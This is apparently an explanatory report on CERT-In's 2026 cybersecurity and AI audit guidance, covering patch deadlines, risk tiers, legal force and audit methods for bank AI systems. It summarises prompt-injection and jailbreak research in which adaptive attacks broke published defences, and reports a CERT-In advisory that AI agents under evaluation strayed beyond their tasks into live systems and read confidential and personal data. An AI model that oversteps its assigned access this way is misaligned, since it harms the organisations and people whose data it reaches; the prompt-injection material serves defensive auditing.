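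More frequent checks are therefore not enough on their own. CERT-In also tells organisations to "assume breach" and plan as if an intruder were already inside. They should divide their networks into sections, give each account only the access it needs, and watch for suspicious behaviour, so that an intruder who gets in through an unrepaired flaw cannot get far.

The nine-hour figure comes from one security firm's observation of one attacker, and CERT-In's Blueprint includes no measurements of exploitation times. But a yearly audit would have been far too slow even if the attacker had needed nine days, so the case for continuous checks doesn't depend on the exact figure. CERT-In still wants periodic audits, and describes periodic, compliance-driven approaches as "required" but possibly insufficient.

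### Twelve hours to close a known hole

The most widely reported part of the Blueprint is its table of repair deadlines. A known exploited vulnerability is a flaw that attackers are already using somewhere, and "crown-jewel" systems are those whose loss would harm an organisation most.

| Finding | Indicative deadline |
|---|---|
| Known exploited flaw, "internet-facing and crown-jewel systems" | Contain immediately; patch, mitigate or remove the exposure within 12 hours where feasible |
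| Critical flaw exposed to the outside | 1 day |
| Known exploited flaw on internal systems | 1 day, unless the organisation adds and documents other protections |
| Critical flaw on high-value internal systems | 3 days |
| High-severity flaw | 5 days, based on risk |
| Any flaw without a patch | Temporary protection, such as isolating the system, until a patch exists |

The wording of the first row is ambiguous. CSO Online's *Indian CERT urges firms to contain exploited internet-facing flaws within 12 hours* (2026) takes it to mean crown-jewel systems that face the internet. It could also cover every internet-facing system and every crown jewel, a much longer list for a large bank. CERT-In also doesn't specify when the 12 hours start. They might start when someone publishes the flaw, when the organisation learns it is affected, or at the first reported attack.

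These deadlines depend on more than severity, as the two invented bank flaws from the CVSS and EPSS comparison show. Flaw B, the medium-severity flaw in the customer portal, has no deadline in the table while attacks on it are only likely. Once attackers are known to be using it, the bank may have 12 hours. Flaw A, the critical one in the reporting tool, gets three days if the tool is internal and the bank counts it as high-value. CERT-In recommends EPSS for deciding what to repair first, so a careful bank would deal with B before the first attack.

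One objection is that organisations cannot repair systems this fast. In 2025 companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws, up from 32 days in 2024, according to Verizon figures that Axios cites. Twelve hours is 86 times faster, though the comparison is rough because the Verizon figure isn't limited to the most urgent cases. Hido Cohen of Dream told Axios that nine hours is "faster than most patch approval processes even convene". Those processes help prevent hasty patches, which can stop a payment system as effectively as an attacker can. A small company may also have nobody at work between Saturday evening and Monday morning.

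CERT-In's wording addresses part of the objection. An organisation can meet the 12-hour deadline without installing a patch by blocking outside access to the system, filtering traffic to it or switching off the vulnerable feature, and can then test the patch properly. The deadline also applies only "where feasible", and Infosecurity Magazine's *India's CERT-In Sets 12-Hour Patch Deadline for Exposed Flaws* notes that CERT-In presented all the periods as indicative, not binding.

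These qualifications make the deadline reasonable but hard to audit. CERT-In doesn't define "feasible", and the table requires a documented reason for taking longer only when the system is internal. A bank that takes four days can nearly always say that 12 hours was not feasible. The auditor's best evidence would be a record made at the time, showing when the bank learned of the flaw, which temporary protections it considered, and who decided to wait.

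### Continuous testing and continuous audits

CERT-In's chapter on testing asks organisations to check their defences continuously and according to risk. Besides scans and penetration tests, it recommends multi-stage simulated attacks, reviews of privileged accounts, checks on suppliers, and trial restorations of backups. CERT-In also wants organisations to test their monitoring. A bank might stage a harmless break-in to see whether an alarm goes off, how long it takes, and whether anyone responds. An audit that only confirms that an alarm system exists would miss failures in detection or response.

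The tests for AI systems include prompt injection, the interfaces other programs use to reach the model, the model's integrity, and the workflows around it. The workflow tests would cover the invoice assistant described earlier, which was dangerous because it could both read outside documents and send email.

CERT-In gives a roadmap for introducing these tests but does not set how often any of them should be run. In the first seven days, an organisation should identify its critical systems, fix its most urgent flaws and switch on logging. By day 30 it should have an inventory of its AI systems, and between days 31 and 60 it should carry out simulated attacks and adversarial tests of its AI. The order is sensible, because an organisation cannot test an AI system that is missing from its inventory, but the pace is very ambitious for one that has none of this in place.

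CERT-In also encourages organisations to join its own exercises. The news agency ANI (2026) reports in *India Steps Up Cyber Defence Against AI-Enabled Threats* that CERT-In held ten of them in June and July 2026. They had 1,470 participants from 345 organisations, or about four people per organisation, in sectors such as power, telecommunications, finance and healthcare. Such exercises can train the people who will coordinate a response, but they don't test each organisation's systems.

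The important recommendation for auditors is one entry in the Blueprint's governance table, where CERT-In lists "continuous cybersecurity audits and assessments" by empanelled auditors, in line with the 2025 audit guidelines. CERT-In is more reserved in the testing chapter, saying that organisations "may" use empanelled auditors "where applicable".

CERT-In doesn't explain what a continuous audit is, and the 2025 procedure suits one badly. The auditor has five days after completing the audit to send CERT-In the report, but an audit that never ends has no completion date. An auditor who works alongside the bank's security team all year may also lose independence by helping to design the alarms, because the 2025 rules treat auditing one's own work as a conflict of interest.

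Both problems become manageable if the bank runs the daily checks itself and the auditor returns several times a year to examine the results and repeat a sample of the checks. Each visit would then have its own scope and report. This is probably the most workable reading, and the two- to three-year contracts that CERT-In already recommends for critical applications would suit it.

### Governing AI systems

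In the Blueprint's chapter on AI governance, CERT-In lists sixteen areas for organisations to consider. The first is oversight, which covers rules for using AI, named people who answer for it, and approval of new uses. The second is an inventory of the AI in use, including "shadow" AI, meaning tools that staff have adopted without approval. An employee who pastes customer complaints into a public chatbot to summarise them creates a flow of personal data that no official inventory shows. CERT-In recommends restricting such uploads and assessing an AI system's risks before it is used.

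To limit the damage when a model misbehaves, organisations should check outside material before the model processes it, restrict what the model can do, and avoid leaving critical actions entirely to AI. For agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, CERT-In adds defined permissions, continuous monitoring and logs, and an emergency shutdown. Restricting permissions is the most dependable of these measures against prompt injection because it still works when a filter misses a malicious instruction.

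To address changes over time, CERT-In also asks organisations to control model versions, verify where a model comes from and reassess AI risks periodically. If a bank's supplier replaces the model, the bank can test the new version before customers use it only if the supplier announces the change in advance or lets the bank keep the old version for a while. CERT-In recommends reviewing suppliers' contractual obligations, and the bank could use that review to add a clause requiring either of these.

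The last of the sixteen areas is the assessment of AI systems themselves. CERT-In distinguishes between ordinary software flaws, weaknesses specific to machine learning, and behavioural problems such as bias, unsafe outputs and decisions that nobody can explain. This is more detailed than the one-sentence definition of an AI system audit in the 2025 audit guidelines, but it still includes no pass marks or test methods.

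### The June guidelines for suppliers

Customers depend on their suppliers for patches, so on 10 June 2026 CERT-In issued guidelines for makers of hardware and software, cloud companies and other technology providers operating in India, including foreign ones. These suppliers should assess their deployed products continuously, search for flaws with both AI and conventional methods, and tell CERT-In and affected customers about critical and high-severity flaws immediately. For a critical flaw in ordinary IT that attackers could probably exploit using AI, CERT-In expects an emergency release; for other reported critical flaws it allows five days. Suppliers of equipment that controls machinery get longer, up to 90 days for medium-severity flaws, because a faulty update can stop a plant. Suppliers' deadlines don't always match their customers'. A supplier may take 15 days to patch a reported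 high-severity flaw that its customer should deal with in five, so the customer has to rely on temporary protections for ten days. CERT-In also says that Indian organisations may test suppliers' products themselves or send in third-party auditors. This could help the bank with the model its supplier hosts, but CERT-In only "advises" suppliers and names no penalty for refusing, so the bank would be wise to put the right to test into its contract.

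### October: AI agents inside Indian systems

On 15 October 2026, CERT-In issued an advisory about attacks that AI agents had already carried out. *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India’s Cyberspace* (Goswamy, 2026) describes this as India's first disclosure of a cyber incident carried out by an AI agent instead of a human.

Some of these agents were being evaluated by companies that develop AI models, not used by criminals. During these evaluations on the open internet, the agents went beyond their assigned tasks and entered the live systems of Indian organisations, where they read business records, including personal data and confidential material. The companies found this in internal reviews and voluntarily reported it to CERT-In. Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) describes these agents as having strayed out of safety tests.

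According to CERT-In, none of the affected organisations had detected the access, and every disclosed case came to light through the AI companies. Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) and Aryan's *Why India's Cyber Agency Is Worried About AI Agents* (2026) report instead that "most" of the targeted companies were unaware. Since disclosure was voluntary, there may be other cases that no company has found or reported.

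CERT-In found the remaining incidents through forensic analysis and threat hunting (searching for signs of intruders without waiting for an alarm). Criminals seeking money had used freely available AI attack tools against Indian organisations. The tools cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours. When victims fixed only some of their weaknesses, the attackers returned within days and attacked on a larger scale.

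All these agents got in through ordinary weaknesses. *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that these included passwords and access keys left in source code, configuration files and the histories of public code repositories. Other weaknesses were cloud accounts with wider permissions than they needed. Repository histories are easy to overlook. If a developer publishes a key by mistake and later deletes it, anyone can still read it in the earlier version, so the owner has to cancel the key itself. CERT-In observed agents finding and using the same exposed credential in separate operations, which is possible only while the credential remains valid.

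Experts told Business Standard that the advisory amounted to a call for tighter cyber security controls. CERT-In had recommended several relevant controls earlier in the year. The Blueprint listed managing secret keys and monitoring cloud accounts, and in June CERT-In asked suppliers to scan their code repositories automatically for exposed credentials.

The October incidents are strong evidence that these organisations' monitoring failed, but weaker evidence against yearly audits, because whether an audit would have caught the problem depended on when each organisation was last audited and whether the auditor looked at its code repositories. A thorough yearly audit could have found a key that had been public for two years, but not one that a developer published a month after the auditor left. An automatic scan of every code change could have caught the newer key the same day.

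Scanning for keys doesn't reveal an intruder who is already using one. The system treats an agent with a valid key as an authorised user, so the only clues are in its behaviour, such as a connection from an unfamiliar network or a program that normally reads ten customer records an hour suddenly reading thousands. An auditor can test the bank's detection by placing a decoy key in a repository, using it from outside with the bank's permission, and timing how long the bank takes to notice.

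## November 2026: risk tiers and the legal standing of the AI audit guidelines

Twenty days after its October warning about AI agents that broke into ordinary systems, CERT-In issued the AI audit guidelines, which cover the AI systems that organisations run themselves, such as the bank's assistant. According to Business Standard, CERT-In argues that governing such systems requires technical testing, human oversight and third-party assurance (examination by someone independent of the organisation) as well as ethical principles and conventional security controls.

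### Whom the guidelines address

The guidelines cover AI systems in government bodies and private companies across all sectors. A ministry that uses AI to sort benefit claims has to classify that system, just as a bank does. The guidelines are for enterprises, so people who use a chatbot at home don't have to classify it. CERT-In's April advisory on frontier AI had a wider audience, including individual users, according to Khaitan & Co.

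According to Business Standard, one duty applies to all companies using AI "in any form or manner". On that wording, the guidelines still cover a company that buys its AI from a supplier. This is sensible, because much of the risk depends on how the buyer uses the system. The supplier of a bank's language model may not know whether the bank has connected it to customers' accounts. But only the supplier knows what data the model was trained on, so the bank needs a contract that entitles it to ask.

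The wording also seems to cover AI that vendors add to software an organisation already uses. If the maker of the bank's accounting software adds an AI assistant in a routine update, the bank has a new AI system to classify.

### The four tiers and the factors behind them

Each AI system belongs in one of four risk tiers: low, moderate, high or critical. The tier depends on how severe a security incident would be and how far the model or agent makes decisions by itself. It also depends on the sensitivity, volume and exposure of the affected data, and on whether the organisation could reverse the changes or recover the data.

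An organisation needs to know a system's tier before any incident, since the tier affects how it audits the system. Business Standard words some of these factors as if an incident had already happened, referring to the data "impacted in the incident". The organisation therefore has to classify the system by the worst incident that could plausibly happen.

The factor about recovering data doesn't capture the harm from a leak. If an attacker deletes a hospital's patient records, the hospital can restore them from a backup. If the attacker publishes the records instead, the hospital still has its data but can't make anyone forget what they read. A hospital that considered only whether it could recover its data would rate the leak as the milder incident, so it would do better to consider whether it could undo the harm to its patients.

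The newspaper lists the factors without weights, so two careful organisations could put the same system in different tiers. Suppose a bank scores a chatbot from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) on each factor, and gives it 3 for severity, 2 for autonomy, 4 for data and 2 for recovery. The average is 2.75, which rounds to 3, so the chatbot is high risk. If the bank uses the highest score instead, the chatbot is critical. Averaging can hide one serious danger among several low scores, but using the highest score would make almost any system with a large store of personal data critical. Starting from the severity of the worst plausible incident, then adjusting the tier for the other factors, limits both problems.

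An organisation that classifies its own systems also has a reason to choose a low tier, because that means less work. If it records its reasoning for each factor, an auditor can at least challenge the result.

### What the tier determines

Higher tiers require deeper, more frequent and more independent audits, more documentation and human oversight, and stricter rules for monitoring, reporting and assurance.

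Business Standard reverses this, almost certainly by mistake, and presents the tier as the result of how thorough, frequent and independent the audit was. On that reading, a loan agent that nobody had ever audited might count as low risk. The same sentence refers to the documentation "needed" and the "applicable" requirements, which makes sense only if the tier determines the requirements. Hindustan Times also reports that CERT-In has compliance requirements for high-risk and critical systems, so there too the tier comes first.

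Human oversight complicates the order because it affects a system's tier and is also required by that tier. A system that acts alone scores higher for autonomy, which pushes it into a higher tier that calls for more human oversight. Once the organisation adds a human reviewer, the system no longer acts alone, and someone may cite the reviewer as a reason to move it to a lower tier with less oversight. The organisation can avoid this by classifying the system as if the reviewer were absent.

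The human reviewer may also provide less oversight than the role is meant to. An employee who must approve 240 loan decisions in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each and will probably accept nearly everything the AI proposes. An organisation that wants credit for human oversight should know how often its reviewers overrule the AI.

Organisations should audit every AI system in the same nine areas, whatever its tier, though audits of low-tier systems can be shallower or less frequent. The six-hour deadline for reporting incidents is also the same for every tier. The reporting requirements that do vary probably concern other things, such as how often the board receives a report on the system.

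### Three invented systems

The following classifications are illustrations, not CERT-In's own examples. All three systems belong to the same bank and could use the same language model, because a system's tier depends on what it does and what it can access.

| | Meeting summariser | Customer chatbot | Loan agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarises internal meetings for those who attended | Answers customers' questions and looks up their accounts | Approves or refuses loans and releases the money |
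| Worst plausible incident | Internal plans leak | Thousands of customers' records leak | Criminals obtain loans on a large scale |
| Autonomy | Low: staff read and correct the text | Medium: it replies without review but can't move money | High: nobody reviews its decisions |
| Data | Internal, limited in amount | Financial, and open to attack from the internet | Income, debts and identity papers of every applicant |
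| Can the bank undo the harm? | Mostly | Not after a leak | Seldom, once the money has gone |
| Likely tier | Low | High | Critical |

The summariser is low risk as long as it is used only for routine meetings. If the board uses it to discuss a merger, or the personnel department uses it in disciplinary hearings, a leak could do serious damage, and the bank should move it to the moderate tier or higher. The bank could instead keep it in the low tier by barring its use in such meetings, provided the bank can enforce the ban.

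The chatbot's risk tier depends more on how it accesses customer accounts than on how well it converses. In one design, the chatbot has a single password to the whole customer database and relies on its instructions to show each customer only their own records. A successful prompt injection could then expose everyone's records. In a safer design, the database checks who has logged in and releases only that person's account, whatever the chatbot requests. An attacker who tricks the chatbot then sees only their own account. The first design is clearly high risk, and arguably critical at a large bank. The bank could make a fair case for rating the second as moderate.

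The loan agent is critical because it acts alone and its mistakes cost money immediately. If criminals found wording for a supporting document that made the agent approve anyone, fifty false applications for 200,000 rupees each would cost the bank ten million rupees over a weekend.

Criminals might not need to trick the agent if they can change the records it uses. On 20 November 2026 CERT-In warned of attackers who altered business records or approval relationships and then let legitimate payment processes send out the money. The method would also work on a loan agent, though the warning didn't describe one. If an attacker changes an applicant's recorded income, the agent can apply the bank's lending rules correctly and still pay a criminal. The bank therefore has to include the records the agent uses when it assesses the worst plausible incident.

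A loan agent can also wrongly refuse an applicant, who may then lose a house purchase that a correction a month later won't restore. This harm doesn't fit easily into a list of factors about security incidents and data, especially if no attacker caused the refusal, but a bank that ignored it would leave out much of what makes lending decisions serious.

For the summariser, the bank's own staff might check the settings once a year and try a few hostile documents. For the loan agent, the bank would want outsiders to test the whole chain from application to payment more than once a year. It would also want a record of each decision and a person who can stop the agent. On 3 December 2026, the Reserve Bank of India gave banks a further reason to treat such a system carefully. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* reports that the RBI's new principles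 call for board-approved frameworks for model risk and independent validation of models from outside providers.

### No relief for small firms and startups

CERT-In stressed that small companies and startups get no exemption and no easier standard if they run high-risk or critical systems, according to Hindustan Times. This emphasis on the top two tiers may mean that CERT-In would accept lighter treatment for lower-tier systems, but it doesn't establish this.

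The main argument for equal treatment is that the harm depends on the system, not on the size of the company that runs it. If a startup with twelve employees sells its loan agent to forty lenders, a flaw in the agent endangers the customers of all forty. An exemption for small companies would also be easy to exploit, because a large lender could avoid the strict requirements by handing its riskiest system to a tiny contractor. The November advisory supports the point about suppliers, because CERT-In found that some of the fraudulent payments affected service providers that support government-linked payments, as well as platforms that handle payouts to vendors and partners.

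The tiers already give small firms some relief, since a startup whose AI only drafts marketing emails can put it in a low tier. A company that builds something more dangerous takes on higher safety costs, and should not be exempt from them because it is small.

The cost of an audit depends mostly on the system, so it takes up a far larger share of a small company's revenue. If a thorough audit costs two million rupees, that is 10 percent of annual revenue for a startup that takes in 20 million rupees and 0.01 percent for a bank that takes in 20 billion. The startup may also have nobody who can examine its system independently, because its only engineers built it. As a result, some useful products will never reach the market, and large companies will face less competition.

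Uniform rules also fit poorly with wider government policy. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) describes the national approach as putting "innovation over restraint", and reports that nearly 90 percent of startups use AI in some form. That figure doesn't show how many of them would face the strict requirements, since using AI to write code or answer emails would rarely make a system high risk. CERT-In has also shown that it can write for smaller organisations by publishing a list of 15 elemental controls for micro, small and medium enterprises.

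A sharp rise in cost between the moderate and high risk tiers may do the most harm by encouraging startups to deliberately understate their systems' risk. A founder who can't afford the requirements for a high-risk system has a strong motive to call it moderate, and the system then gets less scrutiny than it would under a cheaper rule that the founder would follow.

On balance, the case for equal standards is stronger, because a customer who loses their savings is harmed just as much when the company is small. Audits are a real cost for startups, but the government could subsidize them or let a startup commission one audit and show the results to all its customers. If forty lenders each paid for a separate audit of the same loan agent, they would waste most of the money.

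### Legal force

Hindustan Times reports that the guidelines don't specify the legal provision under which CERT-In issued them, the date they take effect, or the consequences for organisations that don't follow them.

The missing provision matters most because disobeying a direction under section 70B is a crime, but ignoring a guideline is not. Nothing published about the AI audit guidelines suggests that CERT-In issued them as a direction. Their title suggests that they are not one, as does CERT-In's website, which lists them separately from its section 70B directions, though the listing is weak evidence. A company therefore probably commits no offence merely by failing to classify its AI systems.

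The word "guidelines" in the title does not by itself show whether the document is legally binding, because people use such labels loosely. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025) refers to CERT-In's "Cyber Incident Reporting Guidelines" and explains that organisations are legally obliged to follow them. Newspapers make the opposite mistake of presenting guidance as mandatory, as *Cert-In Makes Annual Cybersecurity Audit Mandatory for Firms* (Aryan, 2025) did with the yearly audit. Aryan also wrote Business Standard's report on the AI audit guidelines, in which organisations "must" classify their systems, so the word "must" there is not good evidence of a legal duty.

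The legal provisions that the law firm AZB & Partners (2025) linked to the 2025 audit guidelines would not by themselves make the AI audit guidelines binding. The firm pointed to CERT-In's power to give directions, and to 2013 rules that require CERT-In to provide services related to security assurance and audits. But a rule that obliges CERT-In to provide a service doesn't oblige anyone to use it. Even if CERT-In has the power to give binding directions, it still has to exercise it, as it did openly in 2022. A company facing a criminal charge could fairly object that nobody had told it that it was under an order. Mondaq takes a similar view of the 2026 Blueprint, which it describes as "not backed by a statutory rule-making provision".

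The AI audit guidelines give no start date, so nobody can say when an organisation is late. A bank that plans its first AI audit for June 2027 might be seven months late or on time. The 2022 Directions, by contrast, gave organisations 60 days to prepare. A customer who wants the audit sooner has to put a date in the contract.

Several of the requirements bind organisations anyway, because they repeat or overlap with the 2022 Directions:

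| Requirement | Legal status |
|---|---|
| Report security incidents involving AI within six hours | Binding for incidents that the 2022 Directions cover; guidance for any others |
| Keep logs for 180 days and synchronise clocks | Binding for the system logs and clocks that the 2022 Directions cover |
| Put each AI system in a risk tier | Guidance |
| Audit AI systems in nine areas | Guidance |
| Match documentation, oversight and monitoring to the tier | Guidance |

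The Directions contain no risk tiers and set the same reporting deadline for every system, so a bank can't excuse a late report of a data leak on the grounds that it classified its chatbot as low risk. A bank that reports every attack on time has met its binding duty to report, even if it has never classified any of its systems.

A company can still lose money over guidance, because a contract can make it binding even if no one intended that. For example, the audit order that AAATECH disclosed in April 2026 covers "any other government issued guidelines". Read broadly, that phrase includes the AI audit guidelines, although CERT-In issued them almost seven months later. On that reading, the clause would bind AAATECH in its work under the order, but would not require the government department to follow the guidelines in running its own AI.

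Courts may also use guidance to judge whether a company was careful enough. CIO&Leader's *AI Governance* argues that the national AI governance guidelines, which MeitY released in November 2025 (Narayanan and colleagues), set a standard of reasonable care. On this view, a company can no longer defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own. The argument applies at least as well to the AI audit guidelines, which are more specific. If customers sued the bank after a leak, their lawyer could ask why it had never classified the chatbot. The bank could answer that it had protected the accounts in other ways, and a court might agree, since ignoring guidance doesn't prove negligence.

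No official clarification of the guidelines' legal status was known by early December 2026. Parliament may eventually provide a firmer basis. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, reports that the government now says India may need a dedicated AI law, and argues that such a law should follow the risk-based design of the European Union's AI Act and hold the state to the same standard as business. CERT-In's tiers already apply to both. Until a law or a direction makes the tiers compulsory, a ministry that does not classify its benefits system faces no more legal risk under the guidelines than a company does.

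## What an AI security audit must examine

An organisation that follows the AI audit guidelines examines each of its AI systems in nine domains, whatever the system's risk tier. Business Standard names explainability, model risk management, bias and fairness, governance and accountability, and data lifecycle, quality and privacy. The three data topics may be one domain or several, so published accounts leave two to four of the nine domains unnamed.

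None of the named domains is expressly about resisting attacks, which is surprising for a security audit. However, CERT-In lists technical testing, human oversight and incident response among the requirements for effective assurance, and some of these may be separate domains. Tests with hostile prompts could also belong to model risk management. An auditor would need to run them whichever domain they belong to, because the 2025 audit guidelines already define an AI system audit as covering resistance to deliberate manipulation.

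The published accounts list the domains, but the only CERT-In requirement they describe within them concerns traceability. Auditors can fill in some of the detail from common practice. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes audit steps for its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security controls for AI. *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* covers organisations that use AI services, and companion editions cover model developers and companies that build applications on those models. The bank with the customer assistant is a customer of its model supplier and also provides an application to its own customers, so its auditor would need two of the editions. Neither these steps nor the tests on the invented bank that follow are CERT-In requirements.

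### Governance and accountability

An auditor starts this domain by finding out who is accountable for each AI system and whether that person can control it. The evidence includes the bank's AI policy, its inventory of AI systems, the minutes recording each system's approval, and the names of the people responsible. The Cloud Security Alliance also tells auditors to check that an organisation plans its audits according to risk, and to compare the audit schedule with how the organisation uses AI. An organisation that gives an experimental tool and a mission-critical system the same attention in its schedule would fail that check. The Alliance expects an independent assessment at least once a year, with outside AI services included in the scope at regular intervals.

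The auditor also needs evidence from outside the policy file, because an organisation can write a policy without following it. Suppose the bank's inventory lists nine AI services. The auditor asks the accounts department for records of every payment to a software supplier over the past year and finds twelve services that use AI. The marketing department bought the other three on a company card, and nobody approved them or assigned them a risk tier. Payment records are a better starting point than the inventory, because an auditor who checks only the nine listed services could find no problems with them and still miss the other three.

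The auditor can test accountability with a drill. The policy names the head of lending as the person who can stop the loan agent, so the auditor asks the head of lending to stop a test copy on a Saturday evening. If the head of lending has to call an engineer whose account no longer has the necessary permission, the person named in the policy cannot stop the agent. If the agent approved one false application for 200,000 rupees every ten minutes, the bank would lose 1.2 million rupees for each hour of delay.

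### The data lifecycle, data quality and privacy

The data lifecycle covers collection, storage, copying, use and deletion. Mistakes often involve the copies. When a customer closes an account and the bank no longer has a reason to keep the data, it may delete the record from its main database but forget the copies in a training dataset and in the index that the assistant searches. The auditor can pick twenty customers whose data the bank says it has deleted and search every copy for their records. If six of them turn up in the search index, the assistant could still disclose their details.

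Deletion is harder when the bank has already trained a model on the record, because removing the record from the dataset doesn't remove its influence on the model. The bank may have to retrain the model without the record, so the auditor should ask when the bank last retrained the model and which version of the dataset it used.

To check data quality, the auditor draws a sample and compares it with a more reliable source. Suppose the auditor takes 300 past payments from the fraud detector's training data and has an experienced investigator review each label:

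| Label in the training data | Payments in the sample | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 270 | 3 | 1.1% |
| Fraudulent | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| All | 300 | 12 | 4% |

Nearly a third of the payments labelled fraudulent were legitimate, so the detector is learning to block honest customers. A bank that reported only the overall error rate of 4 percent would not reveal this problem. The auditor should therefore calculate the error rate for each label separately, and take a larger sample of the rare one, since 30 payments give only a rough estimate. Wrong labels usually come from carelessness, but if they share an unusual feature, such as the same reference text, the auditor should suspect poisoning.

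One privacy test checks whether a model has memorised its training data. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proposed adding an invented secret, or canary, to the data before training, then measuring whether the model assigns it a higher probability than similar secrets that were not in the data. The bank could add a fictitious customer with a random account number. If the trained model completes that number, it could also complete a real customer's. A model that doesn't reveal the canary may still have memorised other records, especially ones that appear many times in the data. The bank can run this test only on models it trains or adapts itself. For the supplier's model, it has to ask the supplier what tests it ran and what the results were.

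### AI model risk management

Model risk is the risk of harm from a model that is wrong or used for a purpose it doesn't suit. Banks managed this risk long before language models, because a faulty formula for predicting defaults can cause a lender large losses. According to EconoTimes, the Reserve Bank's December 2026 guidance covers AI and machine learning, and applies to large commercial banks, payments banks, regional rural banks and urban co-operative banks. A bank that has an outside provider's model independently validated for the Reserve Bank could give the same validation report to its AI auditor, but nothing published shows whether CERT-In would accept it as enough.

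The auditor would ask for that report, the list of the model's known limits, and the reasons for choosing the model. The auditor also checks that the people who validated the model did not build it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* adds checks on the procedures of companies that develop models. The auditor confirms that the company has model assurance policies and keeps them under version control, so that anyone can see which rules applied when it released a given model. The auditor also looks for policies on logging in the automated pipelines that train models in the cloud.

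A back-test shows how well a model predicts events that have already happened. The auditor runs the bank's default-prediction model on loan applications from 2024, without the outcomes, and compares its predictions with whether the borrowers defaulted over the next two years. A model can be accurate overall and still be wrong about one group of borrowers. Suppose it predicts that 4 percent of all borrowers will default, and 4.2 percent do, but among the self-employed it predicts 4 percent and 9 percent default. The bank will lose money if it starts lending to more self-employed borrowers. The auditor has to use loans that were not in the model's training data, because a model can do well on old cases just by memorising them.

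Back-tests don't account for people trying to deceive the model, so the auditor also needs adversarial tests. Research from 2025 gives reason to be careful with the most common kind.

### How far to trust a prompt-injection test

Many organisations test a language model with a fixed collection of hostile prompts, such as the 500 that the bank uses on its assistant. If none of the 500 succeeds, the auditor can be 95 percent confident, by the same arithmetic as for re-tests, that similar attacks succeed less than about 0.6 percent of the time. But at a success rate of 0.6 percent, an attacker who sends 1,000 such prompts is almost certain to succeed at least once.

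The larger problem is the phrase "similar attacks", because a real attacker studies the defence and changes tactics. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules). Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The paper tested each defence with attacks adapted to it, including some found by automated searches that kept improving the most promising prompts and others found by people looking for weaknesses by hand. These attacks broke all twelve defences and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had already found the same pattern in eight defences for AI agents,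 with adapted attacks succeeding more than half the time against every one.

These researchers attacked defences under laboratory conditions, sometimes with more knowledge of the system than a criminal would have. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that came closer to what ordinary attackers can do. Participants sent 1.8 million prompt-injection attacks to 22 AI agents in 44 realistic settings. More than 60,000 attacks, or about one in thirty, made an agent break its rules, for instance by giving access to data without authorisation. Zou, Lin and colleagues also turned the results into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all of the models broke the rules for most of the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts. This is consistent with the competition's success rate, since 100 independent attempts with a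 one-in-thirty chance each would have a 97 percent chance of at least one success.

All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist attacks better. Their point about method still applies, because a fixed set of prompts measures resistance only to past attacks. Such a set is still useful for checking whether an update has made the assistant worse, since the bank can run the same 500 prompts on both versions. To find out how well the assistant withstands an attacker, the auditor should give skilled testers a set number of days to break it and let them change their approach as they learn. The auditor should also report how many attempts they made, because the board learns very little from being told only that the assistant passed prompt-injection testing.

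A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks can't prove that there is none, so the auditor should also work out what would happen if an injection succeeded. For the invoice assistant, that means assuming it will sooner or later follow instructions in a malicious invoice and checking that it can't send email to unknown addresses. The auditor can confirm that restriction with a few attempts, since the mail server applies it the same way each time, whatever the model writes.

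### Bias and fairness: a worked example

Business Standard names this domain but gives no measure of fairness and no threshold for failing a system. The choice of measure can decide the audit's result. Suppose the bank's loan agent handles 1,000 applications from cities and 1,000 from villages, and the auditor knows that 700 of the urban applicants and 500 of the rural ones are qualified, meaning they would repay the loan.

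| | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 700 | 500 |
| Qualified and approved | 630 | 450 |
| Unqualified but approved | 30 | 50 |
| **Approval rate** | **66%** | **50%** |
| **Qualified but refused** | **10%** | **10%** |

The approval rates differ by 16 percentage points, and their ratio is 50 divided by 66, or 0.76. American employment regulators have used a "four-fifths rule" since 1978, under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. By that standard the agent has a problem. (The rule is for hiring in the United States and doesn't bind an Indian lender, but auditors often borrow it.)

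The agent wrongly refused 70 of the 700 qualified urban applicants and 50 of the 500 qualified rural ones, which is 10 percent of each. It therefore passes the fairness test proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), under which people who deserve a loan should have the same chance of getting one whatever group they belong to.

The bank could close the gap in approval rates by replacing the agent with one that approves 600 applicants from each group:

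| Replacement agent | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and approved | 580 | 480 |
| Unqualified but approved | 20 | 120 |
| **Approval rate** | **60%** | **60%** |
| **Qualified but refused** | **17%** | **4%** |

The ratio of approval rates is now exactly 1, but a qualified applicant from a city is four times as likely to be refused as one from a village. The replacement also approves loans for 120 rural applicants who can't repay, and a default can leave a poor household worse off than a refusal would.

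The conflict comes from the arithmetic, not from how the bank built either agent. A group's approval rate is the share of its members who are qualified times the approval rate among the qualified, plus the share who are unqualified times the approval rate among the unqualified. For the first agent, that gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 in the cities and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50 in the villages. Suppose an agent approves qualified people at the same rate in both groups, and does the same for unqualified people. The groups' overall approval rates can then match only if both groups have the same share of qualified people, or if the agent approves qualified and unqualified people equally often, which would make it useless. The bank therefore has to choose a measure and justify it. It should do so before the auditor calculates anything, because otherwise it could pick whichever measure it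 passes.

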